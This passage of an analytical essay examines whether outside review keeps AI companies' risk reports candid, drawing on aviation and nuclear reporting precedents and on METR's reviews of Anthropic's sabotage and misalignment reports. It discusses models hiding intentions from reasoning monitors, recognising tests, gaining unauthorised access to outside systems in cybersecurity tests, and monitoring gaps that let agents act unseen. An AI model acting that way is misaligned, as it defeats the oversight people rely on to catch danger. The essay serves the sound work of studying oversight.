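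If pilots were willing to report only when their reports were kept from crash victims, the Lexington ruling should have stopped them from reporting. American Airlines' programme did end in October 2008, eight months after the ruling. But the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) attributed the closure to contract talks between the airline and its pilots' union, and to distrust between them, and warned both sides against making safety "a bargaining chip". The foundation, a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety, had publicly defended the confidentiality of these reports, so it would have had good reason to blame the court if it thought the court was responsible.

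American restored its programme in March 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) said it was the last big programme to come back, so other airlines' programmes had lapsed too. The Foundation still called for better protection of the reports in court, which suggests that American and the union reached agreement without waiting for that protection. The labour dispute therefore explains American's lapse much better than the Lexington ruling does.

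The episode is weaker evidence about candour. Neither of the foundation's announcements gives the number of reports before the lapse or after the programme returned. Pilots could also have kept filing reports after Lexington while leaving out details that a lawyer might use. A pilot who used to write "we were tired and missed the call" could write "we missed the call", and the airline would count one report either way.

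The lapse shows that protection depends on trust in the people who run the programme. A pilot who suspects that management wants leverage in a pay dispute has reason to worry about the airline's copy of his report, even if a judge refuses to let plaintiffs see it.

Protection from punishment can also be too broad. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the programme after an FAA inspector complained that it had accepted a case involving a fatal accident, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). The auditors called it a potentially valuable safety tool but found that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse", AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) reported. They wanted the FAA to make clear that the programme was not an amnesty. If employees can file reports mainly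 to avoid penalties they already expect, the number of reports will rise but the regulator may learn little new.

### The nuclear industry's confidential reports

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that run American nuclear power plants founded a safety organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute collects reports of failures and near misses at the plants and sends its analyses to the other operators. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, on condition that they not be passed on without the institute's consent.

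A public-interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the US Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full appeals court for the District of Columbia let the Commission withhold them. The judges held that commercial information that someone voluntarily gives the government is confidential if that person would not customarily release it to the public. They reasoned that a provider who feared publication could stop sending the reports.

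The judges also distinguished between losing a document and getting a less reliable one. A company legally required to supply information must still supply it if it will be published, but publication can affect how reliable the information is. An institute that volunteers its reports can withhold them altogether. Similarly, a company that shares its risk assessments with an outside reader voluntarily can respond to exposure by withholding them, while a company required to share them has more reason to soften what it writes.

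This was again a prediction. The court had no published reports to compare with confidential ones, so the case cannot show that secrecy made plant staff franker. It does show that an industry with a great deal to hide was willing to let its regulator read these analyses as long as the public could not, even though the regulator could order changes at its plants. British civil servants made a similar distinction when they accepted confidential reviewers of Universal Credit but resisted publication.

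Plant operators had an unusual reason to cooperate with one another, since an accident at any plant would damage them all. An AI company may have less reason to cooperate if it thinks it would gain customers from a rival's accident.

### More reports and franker reports

The evidence that legal protection works is strongest for protection from punishment. Short and Toffel compared immunity and privilege directly, and only immunity seemed to encourage companies to come forward. Pilots, who received leniency as well as secrecy, filed thousands of reports. Scheutzow found no benefit from immunity for doctors, but that immunity protected reviewers from lawsuits by the people they judged, rather than rewarding people for admitting mistakes as the EPA and the FAA did.

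Leniency appears to encourage disclosure most when staying silent risks a larger penalty. The Missouri quarries paid a modest penalty if they confessed and could expect a much larger one if they did not. If the EPA had offered the same discount with no prospect of an inspection, a quarry could have avoided the $20,000 penalty by staying silent.

The results on secrecy are weaker than they look because the protections were often incomplete. The legislature narrowed a privilege held by a company in Texas, and an airline lost a protection in Kentucky that another had won in Florida. People who did not trust the law would have written their assessments as if it did not exist, so researchers would have found no effect even if reliable secrecy would have made people franker.

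Nearly all these studies also count reports, and none scores how frankly they were written. Suppose a hospital ward has ten serious errors a year. Before a protective law, nurses report four and explain the cause each time. Afterwards they report nine but explain the cause of only three, because filing a form has become a routine way to avoid blame. Reports have more than doubled, yet the hospital understands three errors instead of four. A law could also leave the number of reports at four but make them far more detailed, and a researcher who counted reports would conclude that it had no effect.

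Airline reports would allow a better test. There were about 18,000 reports on 11,000 incidents, so many incidents must have been reported by more than one person. A researcher could compare how fully two people on the same flight described what went wrong. If one mentioned fatigue and the other left it out, that would be a sign of lost candour, which counting reports could not reveal. The researcher could then check whether such gaps widened after the Lexington ruling.

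A researcher could compare what a company wrote about a factory in an environmental audit with what inspectors found there soon afterwards. If audits in states with an audit privilege missed fewer of the violations, that would be good evidence that secrecy made them franker. But the researcher would need to read the audits, and companies in those states can refuse to show them.

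## What happened to AI companies' risk reports once outsiders reviewed them

Anthropic has let METR read unpublished versions of its risk reports since 2025, whereas companies with an audit privilege can keep their audits from researchers. METR has reviewed four of the reports, in whole or in part. Its reviews are the best available record of how an AI company writes risk reports when the same outsider reviews them repeatedly.

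| Review published | What Anthropic had assessed | What METR used besides the public text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, test data, written and spoken answers |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Further unpublished material, some of it from an earlier review |
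| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |

Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a flaw in the software that guards its successors.

### The practice report of 2025

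Anthropic wrote the first report as an exercise, before its policy required one, and rated the risk of sabotage very low. In August 2025 it gave METR the draft with the planned redactions marked. It also shared a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which was reviewing the report internally. This let METR compare the authors' argument with their colleagues' view of it.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's case relied partly on checking this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training had penalised the model for writing down such intentions, it could have learned to leave them out.

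Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

This is the clearest example in the series of an outside reader making a report more accurate, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to correct itself. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR probably could not have contradicted it. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. Anthropic reported the unwelcome finding even though the engineer's *q* was low.

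METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is too few to catch much, and an employee who doubts the official answers may be reluctant to answer her employer's call for volunteers.

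METR accepted the rating but thought Anthropic was too confident in some of the reasoning behind it. A model might learn to hide bad intentions, or to recognise that it was being tested, without reasoning about either in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of its original 23 objections after Anthropic revised the report or explained itself.

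In its account of the exercise, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had substantially revised its ideas about how sabotage might happen and had changed its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. It did not accept every criticism and published the report and both reviews with some disagreements unresolved. Publishing a critic's objections is a sign of candour, but Anthropic risked little here because both reviews supported the rating.

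METR judged the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had also let its wider technical staff read the redacted text, so many colleagues had a chance to notice a misleading passage (Anthropic, 2025).

### A survey with five changed answers

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised one for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on subjective judgements of what a model could do. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak.

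One of the weak claims relied on a survey. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compares this with the model's system card, where Anthropic had disclosed that three of the 16 at first thought this likely and two thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

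METR thought the report somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their minds, though it was very uncertain how much. The five may simply have misunderstood the question. But if staff learn that only alarming answers lead to a second conversation, some may give a reassuring answer next time. That loss of candour would arise inside the company and would not be caused by outside readers.

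METR needed no special access to find this overstatement, because Anthropic had published the fuller account in its system card. The risk report gave a more reassuring version, and someone who read only that would have thought the staff had been unanimous from the start.

The company was more forthcoming in private. It told METR that methodological problems in one of its sabotage experiments had probably made the model look more capable of sabotage than it was. It also disclosed that an automated check for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks. METR withdrew or downgraded some objections after receiving such explanations, and marked where it had done so. It did not assess whether each piece of private information should have gone into the report.

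After Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private answers had already settled. It did not remove the issue about the wording of the survey result. In its updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR now agreed that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own, but it remained uncertain whether the company's tests would reveal such goals if the model tried to hide them.

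METR (2026) recommends that readers start with its review of the report as Anthropic first submitted it. That review is also the better starting point for studying candour, because Anthropic had already seen METR's objections when it wrote the revised version.

Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto it altogether, but it did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and explained that the missing information was not important to any major conclusion.

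### Five pages on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also assessed the risk that AI models could dangerously speed up research, including research on AI itself. It rated this risk "very low" and gave it five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage.

METR (2026) reviewed those five pages in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that models could speed up research considerably before they could do all of it.

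METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that the model could not yet do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to amend the section. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still described the conclusion as inadequately supported.

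This harsher verdict does not show that Anthropic had become less candid. METR mostly objected to a weak argument, which Anthropic had stated clearly enough for METR to criticise. Anthropic also had little chance to learn from the earlier review, because METR sent its first comments on the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February and the risk report came out the same month.

Three of the four errors made the risk look smaller: Anthropic's first answer on training pressure, its summary of the 16 replies and its miscounted survey answer. That would be consistent with pressure inside the company to reach a mild rating. But the fourth, the flawed sabotage experiment, made the risk look larger. A reviewer checking a rating of "very low" also naturally looks hardest for evidence that it is too low. Four errors are too few to tell whether the cause was pressure or ordinary optimism.

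### The August 2026 report

By August, METR had been reading Anthropic's assessments for a year. The August report contained more damaging admissions than the earlier ones, whereas one would expect fewer if outside review quickly makes a company guarded.

Some of the candour began earlier. In its April risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its processes and wrote that its current standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

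The August report added the 11-month failure of the biological-weapons filters on contractor platforms. Anthropic had one of its models search the affected conversations, and the search flagged 1,197 of them, including 757 from the company's own teams, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but it acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. This admission is good evidence of candour because Anthropic disclosed what it suspected as well as what it knew.

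Anthropic also disclosed that several contractors had obtained a key giving access to its models. Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The newsletter writer thezvi had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them all.

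The change in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" is harder to interpret because it could reflect either candour or caution about the company's reputation. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating, so an author who wanted to reassure an outside reader could have kept it. But the incidents in cybersecurity tests were already public by then, and keeping the old rating would have invited criticism.

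Anthropic's rating for automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low" by August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the rating as unchanged in August, so Anthropic presumably raised it before then. METR had criticised the rating in May. But Anthropic's models had also improved, and its best tests of their research ability could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

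METR's influence may be easier to see in the doubts Anthropic included. In both sabotage reviews, METR had argued that a model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In February, Anthropic discussed this problem while arguing that the model could not undermine its tests. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed four limitations separately, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The change could be a response to METR, or to newer models that recognised tests more often.

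The report also had gaps. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic told readers this.

### A model reviews its own assessment

Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal records to find out what the report's writers knew but left out, which an outside reader usually can't tell. Anthropic published the model's review, which was mostly favourable but included some criticism.

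Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest. Anthropic was asking it whether the company had been honest in the misalignment section, which was mainly about the risk from Mythos 5 and one other model. A model with hidden aims would have reason to approve a reassuring draft, or to add a few harmless criticisms to make its approval seem trustworthy. Anthropic also trained Mythos 5, chose the records it could search and decided to publish the result.

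The criticism deserves some weight because it went against the interests of both. A search of the company's records also found details that Anthropic could check, such as repeated failures of the mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. The praise deserves much less weight. In its March review, METR had recommended using several models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements, to reduce the risk of one model missing something or colluding with another. The accounts of the August check mention only Mythos 5.

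Anthropic completely redacted one incident, so even with the published check, public readers cannot judge whether that incident would change the rating. They do know that the model flagged it as important and that Anthropic accepted the criticism. Without the check, they might not have known how informative the missing incident was.

### How preparing for a reviewer exposed a fourth incident

The strongest evidence in favour of outside review came from preparing for one. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a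 fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to examine, and the company found no other case of similar severity. METR had recommended in its 2025 review that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, because the strength of a claim to have found nothing concerning depends on how good the search was.

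The earlier argument for outside review relied on the author's fear of being caught. In this case, organizing the evidence for an outsider exposed a gap that Anthropic apparently hadn't known about. A hostile reader or a careful internal archivist could have exposed it too, but no one found the missing transcripts in July, when Anthropic was searching for its own purposes and hurrying to publish.

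### Two reviews with different access

In the autumn METR published two reviews of parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. Without the records behind the report, they had little chance of finding out what it omitted.

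The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more information, because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had revised in the same report.

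Anthropic then redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose the redaction, so readers know that part of the evidence is missing, even though they cannot evaluate it.

### When the reviewer is less than candid

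A reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation faces much the same choice as the engineer. A blunt sentence may help readers, but it may also make the company less willing to share its records next time. Her report can therefore be less candid even if everyone at the company has been frank with her.

In METR's pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry. The companies had no right to approve it but received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication.

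The companies could still remove or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not mention the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also admits that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety. It says it made such choices, and let companies leave silently, partly because it needed good working relationships.

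The unflattering claims that METR left out are harder to judge, because a careful reviewer might have dropped the weakest of them even with no relationship to protect. In close cases, even the reviewer may not always know whether she left a claim out because it was weak or to protect the relationship.

A commenter under METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The US Supreme Court described the reverse in *Arthur Young*, where a company that withheld papers risked losing the clean opinion its investors expected. A company that left METR's pilot risked very little, because METR had agreed to let companies leave silently.

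### Six days at OpenAI

The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face were even more open about these pressures. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. They wrote a private report, then returned for two days in early August to ask how OpenAI had assembled its records. They pointed out in a further report that the records were incomplete.

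OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records for a final two-day visit in mid-August. The researchers then learned, for instance, that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an AI agent. A small part of the relevant activity was still missing from the records. The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A reviewer can therefore publish an incomplete account even when the company is helpful and nobody is trying to mislead her.

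The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim passages for commercial reasons, so the researchers paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

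In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. Few reviewers admit this. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the footnote doesn't identify which sentences would have been different without that concern.

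METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms that summer for a separate pilot at OpenAI, in which one researcher from each examined the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

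Omitted and redacted findings make candour harder to measure. Suppose a company knows of ten weaknesses and names seven in its risk report. A reviewer with access to its records finds two more, but she leaves one out because the evidence is shaky, and the company redacts the other. The public still knows of only seven, so the review appears to have added nothing, even though the reviewer knows of nine and the company may now fix the extra two.

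Counting the weaknesses in all the published documents can also hide a company's loss of candour. If the company grows guarded and names only five weaknesses the following year, while the reviewer becomes bolder and publishes two others, the public again knows of seven.

### Whether review made Anthropic's reports franker

Anthropic's reports became more self-critical while METR was reviewing them. We can't credit METR with the change unless we know what Anthropic would have written with no outside reader. The earlier example compared the number of weaknesses two safety teams reported before and after one of them got a new reader. The series on Anthropic includes neither reports from before METR's reviews nor reports from a company with no outside reader.

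Anthropic's series of risk reports offers no period before outside review for comparison, because METR was involved almost from the beginning. A few METR staff gave informal feedback on early drafts of the 2025 report before the official review began. Anthropic's internal reviewers were criticising the same drafts, so some improvements may have been due to them. The company could also expect the public to read most of every report, whether or not METR read it.

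Other changes over the same period could also have produced more admissions. As the models became more capable, an equally honest author would have described greater risks. There was no point in leaving out incidents that were already public, and under the new safety policy Anthropic had less to lose from frank conclusions. In August Anthropic revised the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the same finding could have had different consequences from one report to the next.

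Anthropic also chose to take part. A company that wants a reputation for openness may both invite a reviewer and publish its own failures, without either causing the other. It is hard to check this against a similar company with no outside reader, because the most obvious candidates, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all gave METR unpublished information for its pilot in the spring of 2026.

Even so, the series counts against the idea that outside review makes companies much less candid. After a year of outside criticism, Anthropic was still volunteering failures that no outsider seems to have known about, and it still sent METR the records that exposed a fourth incident. A small loss of candor could easily go unnoticed, though, particularly in documents written for colleagues.

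The drafts by Anthropic's internal reviewers would be a better place to look for a loss of candour. METR read one in 2025 and another in 2026, so it could compare how bluntly the team criticised its colleagues in each and check whether doubts that staff raised in conversation still appeared in writing. However, Anthropic published the team's first review, so when the team wrote the second, it had reason to expect a much wider audience than METR.

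## Which disclosure arrangements keep assessments frank

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. It could check one against extensive unpublished data, but for the other it had only the report itself. Such terms of access also affect the engineer writing an assessment. To decide how plainly to write, she needs to know who will see the full text, what those readers may do with it, and whether any of them could tell if she understated a risk.

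Suppose an AI company uses an automated monitor to check whether its AI agents are trying to get round its safeguards. Two engineers find that the monitor misses 6% of the agents' sessions, and nobody knows what happened in them. One engineer argues in a chat channel that the gap is serious, the other disagrees, and they rate it "moderate". A frank assessment would include the figure, the rating and the disagreement. A softened one would rate the gap "low" and state, truthfully, that monitoring "covers the large majority of sessions".

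To find out what the softened version leaves out, a reader would need the system's logs, the chat messages or a conversation with one of the engineers.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full assessment | What outside readers may do | Who could catch the softened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sent to a regulator | Staff | Question the company or take enforcement action | Colleagues who know about the gap |
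| Full text for a reviewer, redacted text for the public | Staff and the reviewer | Publish criticism without confidential details | Colleagues, or a reviewer who asks the right question |
| Private report to the company, general report to the public | Staff and the evaluator | Advise the company in detail and the public in outline | An evaluator who can compare several companies |
| Embedded evaluator | Staff and the evaluator | Publish findings, minus what the company redacts | An evaluator who can read logs and talk freely to staff |
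| Audit required by law, with a published summary | Staff and the auditor | Give a formal finding | An auditor with a right to see records |

### A summary for the regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so a political opponent could not request them as John Healey requested the NHS risk register.

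The exemption does not limit what the state may do, or stop someone who sues the company from demanding the full assessment in discovery. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and a company can violate the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An engineer who reads about the case may wonder whether the state will one day quote her risk rating.

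If only a summary leaves the company, the assessor may still write the full assessment frankly. But whoever condenses it may soften it, changing "moderate, 6% of sessions unmonitored" to "we have identified some gaps in monitoring and are addressing them". Managers then have a useful assessment, but the regulator has no figure to question and no full assessment to check the summary against.

A colleague who noticed the difference could alert the state. SB 53 protects certain employees who do so, but generally only if they have good reason to believe that the danger is specific and substantial or that the company has broken the law. A gap that the company rates moderate may not qualify. The separate duty to report serious incidents probably wouldn't help either. Goyal and colleagues point out that it covers a narrow set of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's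 behaviour outside a test, and that even the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for reports on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues write that all three regimes require a company to describe its safeguards and the risk that remains despite them. The EU's AI Office sees the most, because companies that sign the code give it their report on each model with almost no redactions. The European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying law. None of the three regimes appears to limit how officials or plaintiffs may use a report against the company that wrote it, whereas the FAA gives some protection to pilots who report minor mistakes.

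### Full text for a reviewer, redacted text for the public

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives nearly the whole risk report, while the public gets a redacted version. The company may redact the public version to obey the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose every redaction, and it aims to give a short reason for each. It can remove from the reviewer's copy only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights.

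Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish a commentary within 30 days. She has to judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable. If she disagrees with a key claim, she also has to say whether any redaction is relevant to the disagreement. She must not disclose confidential information, but the company can't otherwise restrict what she publishes, and she may complain about how it treated her.

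If the engineers write frankly, the reviewer learns about the 6% and the argument. The public might see the figure redacted, along with her comment that the redacted passage supports a higher rating. If the engineers soften the passage, she reads only that monitoring covers the large majority of sessions. An experienced reviewer would ask for the percentage, and Anthropic expects to spend some time on follow-up questions. But the policy gives her no right to logs or messages, so she would have to take the answer on trust.

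Anthropic also relies on its own staff to notice a misleading report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the unredacted version. The company now guarantees it to only 200 people, because it thinks some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing organisation. A smaller circle makes a leak less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone who knows about a gap will read the passage that describes it. Suppose that ten people know about the monitoring gap and the company picks 200 readers at random from a staff of 4,000. The chance that at least one of the ten is among them is

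1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A real company would choose people who work on risk, which improves the odds. Other staff with regular clearance still get a minimally redacted version, so the change affects only the passages that Anthropic hides from them.

Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, it also commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its main procedures. They might notice that a report was published late, but they would miss a rating that was too low.

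Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions.

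Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to require an outside review of all or part of any report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The trust can therefore bring in a reader whom managers would rather avoid, although the review may stay private. An engineer writing a report can't know whether the trust will order a review, so she has some reason to write every report as if it will.

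None of these rules limits what a court can order Anthropic to hand over.

### Private detail and a general public report

An evaluator can instead give the company a detailed report and tell the public less. METR did this in its pilot with four companies, any of which could leave silently. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the pilot was meant to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the industry.

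Engineers would have less to fear from an industry report that doesn't name companies. The public might read that one company's monitor missed some of its agents' sessions without learning which company it was, though with only four companies, readers could probably guess. But an industry report also lets the evaluator catch softened wording by comparing companies. If three companies write that their monitors miss 4%, 7% and 9% of sessions, and the fourth writes only that its monitor covers "the large majority", she can easily see that the fourth left out its number.

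The public may learn very little if only the company receives the detailed findings. In METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, CNA reports. The public got only a broad summary of the details OpenAI received. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

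MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a still more private arrangement for a test of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, put previously unused questions to the model inside a sealed computing environment, which hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's services helped verify that the environment was secure. After the test, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

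A blind test could find the monitoring gap however candid the engineers' assessment was. An evaluator could hide 500 suspicious sessions among the agents' ordinary work without telling the company which ones they are. If the monitor missed 6% of them, she would find about 30 misses. But she would have to think of testing the monitor in the first place.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

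In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Two unnamed people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

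The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Such a ban would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's report is oddly vague.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

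A few months earlier, in June, METR (2026) said in a note on its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Evaluators will have more freedom than METR had if OpenAI keeps to what it told Reuters.

An evaluator who controls her conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk. In the case of the monitoring gap, the 6% figure and the type of session that the monitor misses could help an attacker or a competitor, so the company could reasonably redact both. The evaluator could then publish only that monitoring has a significant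 gap.

Letting company lawyers edit an outside evaluator's report before she publishes it could make engineers more candid or less. They may speak more freely to her if they know the lawyers will remove anything damaging. But they also have less reason to worry that she will catch them understating a risk, because the lawyers could remove that finding too. It would help if she could still report understated risks to the board, whose members can question the engineers' managers.

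In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They want independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

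Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, would not meet that last condition. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical, and the firm may well act on that. Even so, an engineer who softens a rating might expect a business partner to challenge it less than an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would.

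### The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors. The assessors will see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each will assess only a limited subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two published reports |
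| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by reward | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

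Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, protect unwelcome findings fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Conversations with staff have stricter rules. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

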